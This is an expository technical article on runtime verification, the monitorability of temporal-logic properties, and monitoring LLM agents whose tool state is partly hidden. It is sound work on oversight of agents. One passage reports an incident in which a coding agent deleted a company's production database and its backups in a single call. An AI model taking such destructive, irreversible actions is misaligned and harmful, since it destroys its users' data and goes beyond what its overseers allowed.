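# Monitorability of Temporal Properties When the Agent's Environment Is Only Partly Observed

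## What does a runtime monitor see, and what is it asked to decide?

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property, which is a precise statement of what the system should do. The program that does the checking is called a monitor. It reads a finite sequence of events and outputs a verdict, in the simplest case true or false. An online monitor processes each event as it arrives, while an offline monitor processes a recording of the run. Both only report verdicts, and stopping or repairing the system is a separate task.

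Runtime verification grew out of model checking, an older technique that starts from a mathematical model of the system. A model checker examines every run the model allows before the real system starts, while a monitor examines only the run that actually happens. In automata theory, the model checker solves a language inclusion problem (are all the model's runs in the set of acceptable runs?) and the monitor solves a word problem (is this run in the set?). The word problem is much easier. Leucker and Schallhart note that, for nondeterministic finite automata, language inclusion is PSPACE-complete and the word problem is NLOGSPACE-complete, which means roughly that the first can need memory polynomial in the size of the input and the second only logarithmic.

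A monitor also needs no model of the system, so engineers can attach it to a black box. But it checks only the runs it observes, and finding no violation in one run doesn't rule out violations in the next. Leucker and Schallhart recommend the technique especially where a program depends heavily on an environment that nobody has described precisely. This is true of a language-model agent, which is a language model that acts by calling external tools such as databases, file systems and payment services.

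### Events, traces and properties

An event is any observation about the system that someone has decided to record. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues stress in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that the choice of events determines how much information a monitor has and which properties anyone can state. A trace is a sequence of events. Some authors allow one event per step, while others let each step be a set of atomic propositions, the basic facts that hold at that step, which suits settings where several things are true at once. A recorded trace is always finite, whereas a trace that represents a whole run is infinite.

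A property is the set of infinite traces that count as acceptable. Every log is finite and most agent sessions end, but *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) argues for infinite traces because a monitor reads the beginning of a longer behaviour, which logics designed for completed finite traces misdescribe. For the property "no error ever occurs", Leucker and Schallhart think it misleading to give the verdict true just because no error has occurred so far, since the next event might be one. With infinite traces, the monitor's task is to work out whether all, none or only some continuations of the log have the property. If only some do, the verdict is "unknown". An agent's session fits this convention because the database is still there when the session ends, and the trace continues with steps in which no call occurs.

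Researchers usually write properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to "and", "not" and "if … then" (written →). Five operators are enough here.

| Formula | Reading | Holds at step *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next, p | p holds at step *i* + 1 |
| F p | eventually p | p holds at step *i* or some later step |
| G p | always p | p holds at step *i* and every later step |
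| p U q | p until q | q holds at some step *j* ≥ *i*, and p holds at every step from *i* up to *j* − 1 |
| O p | once p | p holds at step *i* or held at some earlier step |

Some authors write the operator O as P, for "past". A trace has the property that a formula expresses if the formula holds at the trace's first step. X and U are enough to define the other two future operators. F p abbreviates "true U p", and G p abbreviates ¬F¬p, which means that "not p" never becomes true. The until operator U is strong, so p U q fails on a trace where p holds forever but q never does.

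X needs care in practice because it depends more than F, G and O do on what counts as a step. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that must turn from green to red. If the rule requires red at the very next step after green, the log "green, pedestrian button, red" violates it, even though the lights worked correctly. One harmless extra tool call in an agent's log would have the same effect.

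### The agent's log and the state behind it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give a formal model of a tool-calling agent. They built it for Agent-C, a system that checks each proposed tool call against temporal rules before the call runs. In the model an agentic system consists of a language model, a tool runner, and a runtime that translates between text and tool calls. The tool runner is itself a pair. One half is the tool state, an assignment of values to all the variables that the tools maintain; for a database this would include the tables and the stored backups. The other half is the tool interface, a function that works like this:

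(current state, tool name, arguments) → (output, new state)

The output is a string of text, and the new state is everything the call has changed. The agent receives only the output. A run cycles through four rules. In *Infer*, the language model produces text, and in *Invoke*, the runtime extracts a tool call from that text. *Execute* applies the interface function and replaces the old tool state with the new one, and *Feedback* appends the output to the language model's input. The cycle ends when the model produces text with no tool call.

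A tool-call trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's calls to its tools, with their arguments and returned results. It does not directly show the state of the tools. A returned message such as "backup complete" is evidence about that state at one moment, and the state can change afterwards without any new message.

In Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C, the monitor sees only tool calls and their outputs unless a tool's developers supply projection functions, which read a value from the tool state without changing it. Each event in the trace then has four parts: the tool, its input, the projected values just before the call, and the output. In one example, a shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. The history of calls and outputs may not show how the customer originally paid, so a function called `payment_method_same` looks it up in the shop's records.

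The model assumes, for simplicity, that only *Execute* changes the tool state, so nothing happens to the database between the agent's calls. If that were true, anyone with the starting state, the interface function and a complete list of calls could replay the calls and compute the present state exactly, and hidden state would be at most a minor problem.

Real databases also change through the work of other people, other programs and scheduled jobs. According to *Backups*, a documentation page from the cloud hosting company Railway, the service keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. It then deletes them without any tool call by an agent. To describe this, the model would need another rule that lets the environment change the tool state on its own without sending output to anyone.

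### A backup, a delete and two identical logs

Suppose an agent manages a database. Three propositions describe each step of its run:

- k: a backup call succeeded at this step.
- d: a delete call ran at this step.
- b: a restorable backup exists now.

The log contains k and d, with at most one call per step. It does not contain b, and the database has no projection function that would reveal it. If a step includes a call, b describes the database just after the call returns. This timing matters because wiping a volume (a unit of storage) on Railway also deletes all of its backups, so a check made just before the call could find a backup that the call then destroys.

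The database owner wants G(d → b), meaning that whenever a delete runs, a restorable backup exists. This is a world property because b is a fact about the environment that the log doesn't record. The nearest substitute is G(d → O k), meaning that whenever a delete runs, a backup call has succeeded earlier. This is a log property because every proposition in it appears in the log.

In each of two runs, the agent makes a backup at step 1 and deletes at step 3. In the second run, a retention job removes the backup at step 2.

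| Step | Log entry | True in run 1 | True in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | k, b | k, b |
| 2 | no call | b | none of the three |
| 3 | d | d, b | d |
| 4 and after | no call | b | none of the three |

The log property holds in both runs because the only delete comes at step 3, and O k is true there, since k was true at step 1. The world property holds in run 1. It fails in run 2 because d is true at step 3 while b is false, and no later event in that run can reverse the violation.

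An observation function, the standard tool for describing such cases, maps what happens to what the monitor receives. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines its value at a single step as the set of propositions that are both true and visible. Here the visible propositions are k and d, so the step {d, b} becomes {d}, and the step {b} becomes the empty set. Applied step by step, the function turns both runs into the sequence {k}, ∅, {d}, ∅, ∅ and so on. Bollig calls two finite traces indistinguishable to an observer when their observations are the same. A monitor that computes its verdict from the log alone must give runs 1 and 2 the same verdict, so a verdict of true or false on the world property is wrong for one of them.

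Bollig's function keeps an entry for every step, even if the entry is empty, so the observer can at least count steps. He also describes an asynchronous variant that erases the empty entries. A plain list of tool calls resembles this variant because it would read k, d, with no sign that anything could have happened in between. The two runs look the same under either version.

The log property can also fail when the world property holds, so neither implies the other. This happens if a scheduled job makes the backup and the agent deletes without ever having called the backup tool, because the log then contains d but no k.

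An incident in April 2026 showed how far the visible record can diverge from the state of the storage in this direction. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, that on April 24 a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to its provider, Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway's early communications suggested neither the database nor any backup was recoverable. By April 27 Railway had recovered the data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the delete call had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up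 any backups. Anyone judging from the call and the dashboard would have set b to false, even though the data could be restored.

The log property G(d → O k) is still useful because it detects when an agent deletes a database without first making a backup, which is careless even if a scheduled job happens to have saved the data. The property tests the agent's procedure, so how reliably a pass indicates a surviving backup depends on how the environment usually behaves.

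### The future and the hidden present

Bollig gives two reasons why a monitor's verdict may remain open: the run is typically infinite but the monitor has only a finite prefix of it, and the monitor typically observes only some of the system's actions or propositions. Either can lead the monitor to output "unknown", but they require different remedies.

The first kind of uncertainty arises even for the log property. Suppose the log contains no calls yet. If the next call is a delete, G(d → O k) fails. If it is a successful backup, no later delete can break the property, because O k stays true from then on. Even with complete access to the database, the monitor would have to wait, because the agent has not yet made the call that will decide whether the property holds.

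The second kind of uncertainty appears once the log reads k, no call, d. Whether a backup existed at step 3 is now a fixed fact about the database, but the monitor can't determine it because the log never recorded b. Waiting helps only if some later entry depends on whether the backup was there. The world property is subject to both kinds of uncertainty at once. A live reading of b at step 3 would have distinguished the two runs, but in run 1 it would still have left open whether a later delete, say at step 50, would occur without a backup.

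Hidden state also rules out a form of reasoning that works well in model checking. If a finite-state system returns to an earlier state, it can repeat the same loop forever, so a finite run can show that an infinite one exists. Leucker and Schallhart point out that this reasoning does not carry over to monitoring. The states a monitor reads usually contain the values of only a few variables of interest, and two moments that agree on those may differ in everything else. In run 2, the log looks the same at step 2 as it would on a quiet day with the backup still in place.

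A hidden fact is a different problem from a lost log entry. The log in the backup example lists all the agent's calls accurately, but b is not in it. If entries were lost, the monitor might also miss k or d, and then even the log property would be in doubt. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) explicitly separates the two problems. Traces in its setting have no gaps, and the uncertainty comes from events that the monitor cannot tell apart.

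## When does a finite trace settle a temporal property?

If a monitor can see every proposition that a property mentions, the only uncertainty left is about the future. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), handle it with a three-valued semantics called LTL3. The formulas are those of ordinary LTL, and only their values on finite traces are new. Write u for the finite trace recorded so far, σ for an infinite trace, and uσ for u followed by σ. The value of a formula φ on u, written [u ⊨ φ], is

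- true if uσ satisfies φ for every σ,
- false if uσ satisfies φ for no σ,
- ? otherwise, which means that some continuations satisfy φ and others violate it.

"Every σ" covers every infinite sequence of steps that the propositions allow, including ones the real system could never produce. The monitor has no model of the system, so it can't exclude any of them. With a model, it could exclude some, but it might then encounter a trace that the model rules out.

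All three values can occur for ¬d U k, which means that a backup call eventually succeeds and no delete runs before it. The formula is false if a delete comes first and true if the backup comes first, whatever happens later. Until one of them happens, the value is ?. Bauer and colleagues use an example of the same form, in which d is the start of a thread and k is the end of a program's initialisation.

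### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

Kupferman and Vardi called a finite trace a good prefix for a property if all its infinite continuations have the property, and a bad prefix if none of them do. The LTL3 verdict is therefore true on exactly the good prefixes and false on exactly the bad ones. Bauer and colleagues later added the ugly prefix, a finite trace that no finite continuation can turn into a good or a bad one. After an ugly prefix the verdict will always be ?, so the monitor can stop.

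| Property | Good prefixes | Bad prefixes | Ugly prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gp | none | every trace with a step where p is false | none |
| Fp | every trace with a step where p is true | none | none |
| GFp | none | none | every finite trace |
| G(a → Fb) | none | none | every finite trace |

For Gp, a single step without p makes a trace bad. No trace is good, because the next step could always lack p. No trace is ugly either, because after any trace, one step without p would give a definite verdict. For Fp, a single step with p makes a trace good, and no trace is bad or ugly.

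GFp means that p holds infinitely often. Any finite trace can be continued so that p holds at every later step, which satisfies the property, or so that p never holds again, which violates it. The trace is therefore neither good nor bad. The same is true of every finite extension of the trace, so the trace is ugly. Even the empty trace is ugly, so the monitor can stop before it reads anything.

The request-response property G(a → Fb) means that every request a gets a response b at the same step or later. As with GFp, no finite trace settles it. Whatever the trace contains so far, the property holds if every later step contains b, and it fails if every later step contains a and none contains b. Even a million steps without a response do not make the trace a bad prefix, since the response could come at the next step. A property with a deadline, such as "b within ten steps of a", does have bad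 prefixes.

LTL3 gives the verdict ? whether or not a definite verdict is still possible, so a prefix with this verdict is not necessarily ugly. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) gives the example of p U q on a trace where only p has held so far. A step with q would make this trace good and a step with neither proposition would make it bad, so it is currently neither good, bad, nor ugly. An engineer can tell whether a definite verdict is still possible by checking whether the monitor can still reach a state with a definite output. A property is monitorable in the classical sense if the monitor can always still reach such a state.

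### Impartiality and anticipation

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) states two rules that a semantics for monitoring should obey. Impartiality allows a formula to be true on a finite trace u only if every infinite continuation of u satisfies it, and false only if none does. Anticipation requires the value to be true as soon as every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, and false as soon as none does.

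A semantics is impartial if it calls a finite trace true or false only when no continuation could change that verdict. No two-valued semantics can be impartial. After one step, the truth of Xp depends entirely on the next step, but a two-valued semantics must already assign it true or false. LTL3 satisfies both impartiality and anticipation, the rule that a verdict must be given as soon as all infinite continuations agree on it, because its definition combines the two rules.

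Together the rules make definite verdicts permanent. Suppose [u ⊨ φ] is true, and let v be any finite sequence of further steps. By impartiality, every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ. Every infinite continuation of uv is also an infinite continuation of u, so it satisfies φ too. By anticipation, [uv ⊨ φ] is therefore true. The proof for false is the same with "violates" in place of "satisfies".

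The proof needs both rules because impartiality alone prevents a monitor from changing its verdict from true to false, but not from true to ?. Bollig also proves that verdicts are permanent for an observer who sees only some of the propositions. Further observations can shrink the set of runs compatible with the log but never enlarge it, so a verdict that was correct for all of those runs stays correct.

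Because LTL3 is anticipatory, the values of a formula's parts don't always determine the value of the whole. On the empty trace, p and ¬p both have the value ?, yet p ∨ ¬p is true because it holds on every trace. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) describes a three-valued semantics that does compute a formula's value from the values of its parts. Evaluating a finite trace takes polynomial time under this semantics, whereas it is PSPACE-complete under LTL3, but this semantics can't recognise formulas that are always true or always false.

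Some older monitoring algorithms report a violation only when they find an "informative" prefix, one that contains all the evidence against the formula as written. This requirement can delay a verdict or prevent it altogether. Bauer and colleagues compare three ways of writing "always p": Gp, G(p ∨ X false) and G(p ∨ F false). All three hold on the same infinite traces, since "false" never becomes true. Suppose p holds at step 1 and fails at step 2. Under LTL3, all three are false at step 2. An algorithm that needs an informative prefix reports the violation of Gp at step 2 and of G(p ∨ X false) at step 3, but it never reports the violation of G(p ∨ F false), because the evidence against F false includes every future step and no finite trace contains them all.

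### Building the monitor

The construction uses Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if it can read it in such a way that it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. It may be nondeterministic, with several possible next states for the same input. Bauer and colleagues build a monitor for a formula φ in six steps:

1. Write down φ and its negation ¬φ.
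2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the infinite traces satisfying it.
3. For each state in each automaton, test whether the automaton would accept any infinite trace at all if it started there. This is a search for a reachable loop through an accepting state, and it takes linear time.
4. Reinterpret both automata as machines that read finite traces, and make the accepting states those that passed the test. The machine for φ now accepts u exactly when some continuation of u satisfies φ, and the machine for ¬φ accepts u exactly when some continuation violates φ.
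5. Make both machines deterministic. The standard method uses sets of old states as the new states, so that each event leads to exactly one next state.
6. Run the two machines side by side as a single machine with three outputs, and merge any states that behave identically.

The output is true if the machine for ¬φ rejects u, because then no continuation violates φ. It is false if the machine for φ rejects u. If both machines accept u, the output is ?. The machines can't both reject u, since every continuation either satisfies φ or violates it.

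For ¬d U k, with at most one call per step, the automaton for the formula needs two states. It stays in "waiting" while no call occurs and moves to "done" when k occurs, after which it accepts anything. A d in the "waiting" state leaves it with no next state. The automaton for the negation stays in "clear" while no call occurs, moves to "broken" when d occurs, and has no next state if k occurs first. All four states pass the test in step 3. Here is what happens on two short logs that both begin with a step without a call:

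| Log so far | Machine for ¬d U k | Machine for its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | waiting | clear | ? |
| no call | waiting | clear | ? |
| no call, k | done | no state left | true |
| no call, k, d | done | no state left | true |
| no call, d | no state left | broken | false |

The finished monitor has three states, one for each output. It also monitors the log property G(d → O k), which requires a successful backup call before any delete. If neither call ever occurs, G(d → O k) holds and ¬d U k fails, because U requires k to happen eventually. But no finite trace can establish that neither call will ever occur, so the two properties have the same good and bad prefixes. On the log "k, no call, d", the monitor outputs true at step 1 and never changes its output.

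The test in step 3 removes nothing in this example, but in general the monitor needs it for anticipation. When p is missing, an automaton built directly from G(p ∨ F false) may enter a state from which it can accept only if "false" eventually becomes true, which is impossible. The test detects this, so the monitor outputs false immediately.

Steps 2 and 5 can each make the machine exponentially larger, so a monitor may be doubly exponential in the length of its formula. For some formulas, no smaller deterministic monitor exists. Bauer and colleagues checked how much this matters on the 97 usable LTL formulas in a public collection of 447 specifications that Dwyer and colleagues had gathered from real projects. The monitors were all small. For 54 formulas, the monitor had about as many states as the formula had symbols, but the other 43 gave a useless monitor with a single state that outputs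 ? forever. Where determinisation takes too much computation, Bauer and colleagues' software skips it and tracks the set of possible states while the monitor runs.

The steps after step 2 do not require the formula to be in LTL. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) applies the same procedure to a logic for concurrent programs, in which the order of two independent actions should make no difference. The resulting monitor gives the same verdict for every possible order of the independent actions, but it can grow far beyond doubly exponential size.

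### "Presumably true" and "presumably false"

Request-response properties are common in practice, and LTL3 outputs only ? for them. Bauer and colleagues therefore split ? into two values, in a logic they call RV-LTL. They choose between the two with an older semantics, FLTL, which treats the finite trace as complete. Under FLTL, Fp is true if p holds at some recorded step, and Gp is true if p holds at every recorded step. Xp is false at the last step because no next step exists. A second operator, weak next, is true there. Under FLTL, every formula is either true or false on every non-empty finite trace.

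RV-LTL returns the LTL3 verdict when that verdict is true or false. When the LTL3 verdict is inconclusive (?), RV-LTL returns "presumably true" if the formula is true under FLTL and "presumably false" if the formula is false under FLTL. The monitor runs an LTL3 machine and an FLTL machine together and combines their outputs.

Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, illustrate the difference with G(a → Fb) on two one-step traces. On a trace containing only the unrelated event c, the verdict is "presumably true" because no request is pending. On a trace containing only a, it is "presumably false" because the request a has no response b yet. LTL3 gives ? on both. If b follows a, the verdict becomes "presumably true", and another a changes it back to "presumably false". The verdict can keep alternating forever, so neither of these values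 is permanent.

RV-LTL's verdicts "presumably true" and "presumably false" indicate whether the property would hold if the trace ended now, not how likely it is to hold. An operator can use "presumably false" on the trace a to see that a request is still open, but the verdict is the same whether the response is a second away or will never come. Similarly, Gp is "presumably true" whether p has held for one step or a million. Estimating a probability would require a model of how likely each continuation is, which RV-LTL doesn't have.

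The new values depend on the formula's syntax. On infinite traces, ¬Xp and X¬p both mean that p is false at the next step. At the last step of a finite trace, Xp and X¬p are both false under FLTL because each requires a next step, so ¬Xp is "presumably true" while X¬p is "presumably false". Bauer and colleagues accept this so that a formula and its negation always have different values. In LTL3, both can be ? at once.

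### When the agent's session is over

Kauffman and colleagues distinguish monitoring a running program, which requires infinite traces, from checking the log of a terminated program, where a finite-trace semantics is usual. An agent's session can be treated in the second way once the agent is certain to make no more calls. Suppose a means the agent locks a table and b means it releases the lock. If the log ends with the table locked, the verdict on G(a → Fb) is "presumably false" while the session is running and false once it has ended. The monitor needs a separate signal that the session has ended, because the log would contain the same calls if the agent had only paused, perhaps to wait for a slow tool.

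Treating the trace as complete changes what some formulas mean. GFp, which on an infinite trace requires p to hold infinitely often, is true on a complete finite trace exactly when p holds at the last step, because there is no later step at which p could hold. The two backup properties that share a monitor can also differ in truth value. In a finished session with no backups and no deletes, G(d → O k) is true and ¬d U k is false. Someone who meant only "no delete without a backup first" would get a false alarm from ¬d U k in every such session.

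The infinite-trace convention, which adds an endless series of steps without calls after the session, also gives every formula over the logged calls a definite value, but that value can differ from the one under the finite-trace semantics. If a session ends with a successful backup call, GFk is true under the finite-trace semantics but false under the infinite-trace convention, because k never holds in the added steps. The choice of convention therefore depends on whether the property is about the session or about the database, which remains after the session ends.

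Neither convention helps when part of the state is hidden. Suppose the session in the backup example ends right after the delete at step 3. Under the finite-trace semantics, the world property G(d → b) is true in run 1 and false in run 2, where the retention job removed the backup. These values are final because the session has ended, but both runs produce the same log, so the monitor can't determine which value is correct.

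A program that evaluates G(d → b) directly on this log reports a violation in both runs. The semantics counts any proposition missing from a step as false, and b is missing from every step because nobody recorded it, so the program would report a violation for every session that contains a delete. The correct output is "unknown". Since the agent will make no more calls, only evidence from outside the log, such as an inspection of the storage, could change that output.

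## Which properties are monitorable when every event is observed?

A monitor for GFp outputs ? forever, whereas a monitor for Gp can at least detect violations. Researchers call properties that are worth monitoring "monitorable", but their definitions differ. The definitions below assume that the monitor observes every proposition in the formula at every step, so only the future is unknown.

### Four definitions

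In a widely cited 2006 definition, Pnueli and Zaks call a property monitorable after a finite trace s if some finite continuation u makes su a good or a bad prefix, which means that s is not ugly. For example, (p ∧ Fq) ∨ FGr is monitorable after any trace that starts with p, because a later q would make it true. If p is false at the first step, only FGr can still make the formula true. No finite trace settles FGr, so the formula is not monitorable after such a start.

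To call the property itself monitorable, one has to say after which traces. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, found two readings in the literature:

- A property is classically monitorable if it is monitorable after every finite trace. It then has no ugly prefix.
- A property is weakly monitorable if it is monitorable after at least one finite trace. This is the same as being monitorable after the empty trace, since any good or bad prefix is a continuation of the empty trace.

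Bauer and colleagues use the classical reading, which many later papers credit to Pnueli and Zaks. Aceto and colleagues think the weak reading is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks meant, because they called a property non-monitorable only if there was no trace after which it was monitorable. A paper that cites the 2006 definition may therefore be referring to either class.

The property a ∧ GFa is weakly monitorable but not classically monitorable. It requires a to hold at the first step and infinitely often overall. If a does not hold at the first step, the one-step trace is a bad prefix, which makes the property weakly monitorable. If a does hold, only GFa is left to check, and no finite trace can settle it. That one-step trace is therefore ugly, so the property is not classically monitorable.

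Amjad and colleagues also define strong monitorability, which requires every infinite trace to have a good or a bad prefix. Xp is strongly monitorable because the first two steps of any trace determine whether it holds. Gp is not, because a trace in which p always holds has no good or bad prefix.

In 2012, Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier proposed an alternative definition of monitorability that depends on the verdict domain, the set of verdicts a monitor may output. One of their domains has four values: true, false, "currently true" and "currently false". The last two are provisional, like the "presumably" verdicts of RV-LTL. Aceto and colleagues explain that every property is monitorable in this domain because the definition does not require a permanent verdict. Even FGp is monitorable, although no sound monitor can reach a permanent verdict on it.

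### Safety and co-safety properties

A property is a safety property if every infinite trace that violates it has a bad prefix. The standard example is Gp. The log property G(d → O k) from the backup example is also a safety property, since the first delete without an earlier backup completes a bad prefix. A property is a co-safety property, or guarantee property, if every infinite trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. The standard example is Fp.

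All safety properties are classically monitorable. To prove it, take a safety property P and any finite trace s.

1. If every infinite continuation of s satisfies P, then s is a good prefix.
2. Otherwise, some infinite continuation of s violates P. Since P is a safety property, this infinite trace has a bad prefix.
3. If the bad prefix is longer than s, then s has a finite continuation that is bad. If it is not longer than s, then s is itself bad, because every extension of a bad prefix is bad.

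In each case s is not ugly. The result for co-safety properties follows because the negation of a co-safety property is a safety property, and negation swaps good and bad prefixes but leaves the ugly ones unchanged.

The classically monitorable properties are also closed under conjunction and disjunction. Suppose P and Q are classically monitorable. Then any finite trace s has an extension t that is good or bad for P. If t is bad for P, it is bad for P ∧ Q. If t is good for P, it has an extension u that is good or bad for Q. Since u is still good for P, it is good or bad for P ∧ Q. The result for disjunction follows by negation.

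*On monitoring linear temporal properties* (Havelund and Peled, 2023) gives a shorter proof with a small gap. It finds one good extension of s for P and another for Q, then takes the longer of the two. But the longer extension may not continue the shorter one, because the two may contain different events. The proof above avoids this gap by extending the trace for one property and then extending the result for the other. Amjad and colleagues do the same in a proof they checked with the proof assistant Isabelle.

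It follows that every finite Boolean combination of safety and co-safety properties is classically monitorable. One example is Fp ∨ Gr. It is not a safety property, because a run without p in which r fails once violates it, yet every finite prefix of that run can be extended with p to satisfy it. It is not a co-safety property, because a run where r always holds and p never does satisfies it but has no good prefix. It is still monitorable, because appending a step with p turns any finite trace into a good prefix, so no trace is ugly.

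An infinite combination of classically monitorable properties may not be classically monitorable. For each number n, the property "p holds at n or more steps" is classically monitorable, but the conjunction of all these properties is GFp, which is not. Even the conjunction of two weakly monitorable properties may not be weakly monitorable. Both GFq ∨ Xp and GFq ∨ X¬p have good prefixes of two steps, but their conjunction is equivalent to GFq, which has none.

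The property Xp ∨ GFp is weakly monitorable, unlike GFp, but not classically monitorable. If p holds at the second step, the trace is good. If it doesn't, the formula can be true only if GFp holds, and the trace is ugly.

### Verdicts that come always, sometimes or never

Havelund and Peled classify properties by how often a run that violates the property has a bad prefix, and how often a run that satisfies it has a good prefix. Each answer can be "always", "sometimes" or "never", which gives nine combinations. The first nine rows of the table show one property for each.

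| Property | Bad prefix when violated | Good prefix when satisfied | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xp | always | always | strong |
| Gp | always | never | classical |
| G(d → O k) | always | sometimes | classical |
| Fp | never | always | classical |
| ¬d U k | sometimes | always | classical |
| Fp ∨ Gr | never | sometimes | classical |
| a ∧ GFa | sometimes | never | weak only |
| (p ∨ GFp) ∧ Xq | sometimes | sometimes | weak only |
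| GFp | never | never | not even weak |
| Xp ∨ GFp | never | sometimes | weak only |

Safety properties have "always" in the second column, and co-safety properties have "always" in the third. Liveness properties have "never" in the second column, so any finite trace can be continued into a run that satisfies them. Havelund and Peled add the names "morbidity" for properties with "never" in the third column and "quaestio" (from the Latin for "question") for properties with "sometimes" in both.

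The same monitor works for both backup formulas, G(d → O k) and ¬d U k, although the first is a safety property and the second is a co-safety property. A run in which neither d nor k occurs satisfies the first formula but has no good prefix for it, and violates the second but has no bad prefix for it.

A property with "always" in either column is classically monitorable, and one with "never" in both is not even weakly monitorable. Each of the other three combinations includes some properties that are classically monitorable and some that are not. For example, Fp ∨ Gr and Xp ∨ GFp have the same pair of entries, but only Fp ∨ Gr is classically monitorable.

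A property can also be classically monitorable even though its monitor can't detect some kinds of violation. Havelund and Peled cite an example from Falcone and colleagues, which in the notation used here is G((a → Fb) ∧ ¬(a ∧ Xa)). It requires that every request gets a response and that requests never come at two consecutive steps. Any finite trace becomes bad if two consecutive requests follow, so the property is classically monitorable. But its monitor behaves exactly like one for G¬(a ∧ Xa) and never reports a missing response.

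### Weaker demands on monitors, more monitorable properties

In the framework of Aceto and colleagues, a monitor accepts or rejects a run based on a finite prefix and can't retract the verdict. It must also be sound, meaning that it never accepts a run that violates the property or rejects one that satisfies it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that never gives a verdict is sound for every property. Each further requirement leaves fewer properties with a suitable monitor.

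| Demand on a sound monitor | Properties that have such a monitor |
|---|---|
| none | all |
| it gives a verdict on at least one run | weakly monitorable |
| after every finite trace, it can still give a verdict on some continuation | classically monitorable |
| it rejects every violating run | safety |
| it accepts every satisfying run | co-safety |
| it gives a verdict on every run | both safety and co-safety |

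An operator whose drone must never enter a restricted zone may need a monitor that catches every violation, which is possible only for a safety property. A monitor that catches only some violations may be enough for a debugging tool.

The last row holds for infinite runs. Aceto and colleagues also allow runs that end, and in that setting only trivial properties have a monitor that gives a verdict on every run. The run might end before its first event, so the monitor would have to accept or reject the empty trace. Since verdicts are permanent, it would then have to give the same verdict on every other run. If the monitor can detect that a run has ended, it can evaluate the completed trace, and every property becomes monitorable.

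For regular properties, which include everything expressible in LTL, Aceto and colleagues also show that every weakly monitorable property can be written in one of two forms. One is a safety formula that can fail, joined by "and" to an arbitrary formula. The other is a co-safety formula that can succeed, joined by "or" to an arbitrary formula. For example, the safety part of a ∧ GFa is a, and the co-safety part of Xp ∨ GFp is Xp. A tool can build a monitor from the safety or co-safety part alone, but how much the monitor detects depends on how that part was chosen.

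### The cost of deciding monitorability

An engineer can decide whether an LTL formula is classically monitorable by building its monitor and checking whether every reachable state can still lead to true or false. Havelund and Peled point out that the check must consider both verdicts together. For example, the monitor for (p ∧ Fq) ∨ (¬p ∧ Gq) can never output false if p holds at the first step, and can never output true if p doesn't. The formula is still classically monitorable because one verdict remains possible in each case. The monitor may have doubly exponentially many states, but Havelund and Peled expect this to be tolerable because the check runs before monitoring starts and most formulas are short.

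Published complexity results appear to conflict, partly because some concern automata and others concern formulas. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) gives the result that deciding classical monitorability is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic Büchi automata, and states the same for LTL formulas. Havelund and Peled instead state that the problem for LTL is EXPSPACE-complete, which would make it one of the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. The two statements about LTL can't both be right, since strictly more problems are known to be solvable with exponential memory than with polynomial memory.

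The EXPSPACE upper bound is sound. An LTL formula may be exponentially shorter than its Büchi automaton, so an algorithm that uses memory polynomial in the size of the automaton may use memory exponential in the size of the formula. The lower bound is less certain. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015) could not prove any hardness beyond PSPACE for LTL and treats the exact complexity as open.

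Havelund and Peled's proof of the lower bound starts from liveness, which is known to be EXPSPACE-complete to decide for LTL. It relies on the claim that, for any satisfiable φ, the formula Fφ is classically monitorable exactly when φ has a good prefix. This fails for φ = GFp ∨ G¬p, which says that p holds infinitely often or never:

- Fφ is true on every run. If p holds infinitely often, φ holds from the start. If p holds only finitely often, φ holds after its last occurrence. Fφ is therefore classically monitorable.
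- φ has no good prefix. After any finite trace, p could hold once more and then never again, which violates φ.

The printed proof therefore does not establish the lower bound, although the bound may still be true. These papers support the claims that the problem is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic Büchi automata, and that for LTL it is PSPACE-hard and can be solved in exponential space.

A similar argument does work for weak monitorability. Take any LTL formula φ and a proposition q that does not occur in it. The formula φ ∧ GFq has no good prefix, because q could always stop occurring. Its bad prefixes are exactly those of φ, because any continuation that satisfies φ can also contain q infinitely often. So φ ∧ GFq is weakly monitorable exactly when φ has a bad prefix, that is, when φ is not a liveness property. Deciding weak monitorability for LTL is therefore EXPSPACE-hard.

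Recognising safety properties is easier. Havelund and Peled cite a proof that the problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL, and the same holds for co-safety properties, since negating the formula turns one problem into the other.

### Monitorability as topology

Diekert and Leucker define monitorability topologically, without relying on any particular logic. They treat the possible runs of a system as points in a space and observations as open sets. A property A is monitorable if every non-empty open set U contains a non-empty open set V that lies entirely inside A or entirely outside it. In terms of traces, U represents what the monitor has seen so far, and V represents a longer observation that settles whether the run satisfies A.

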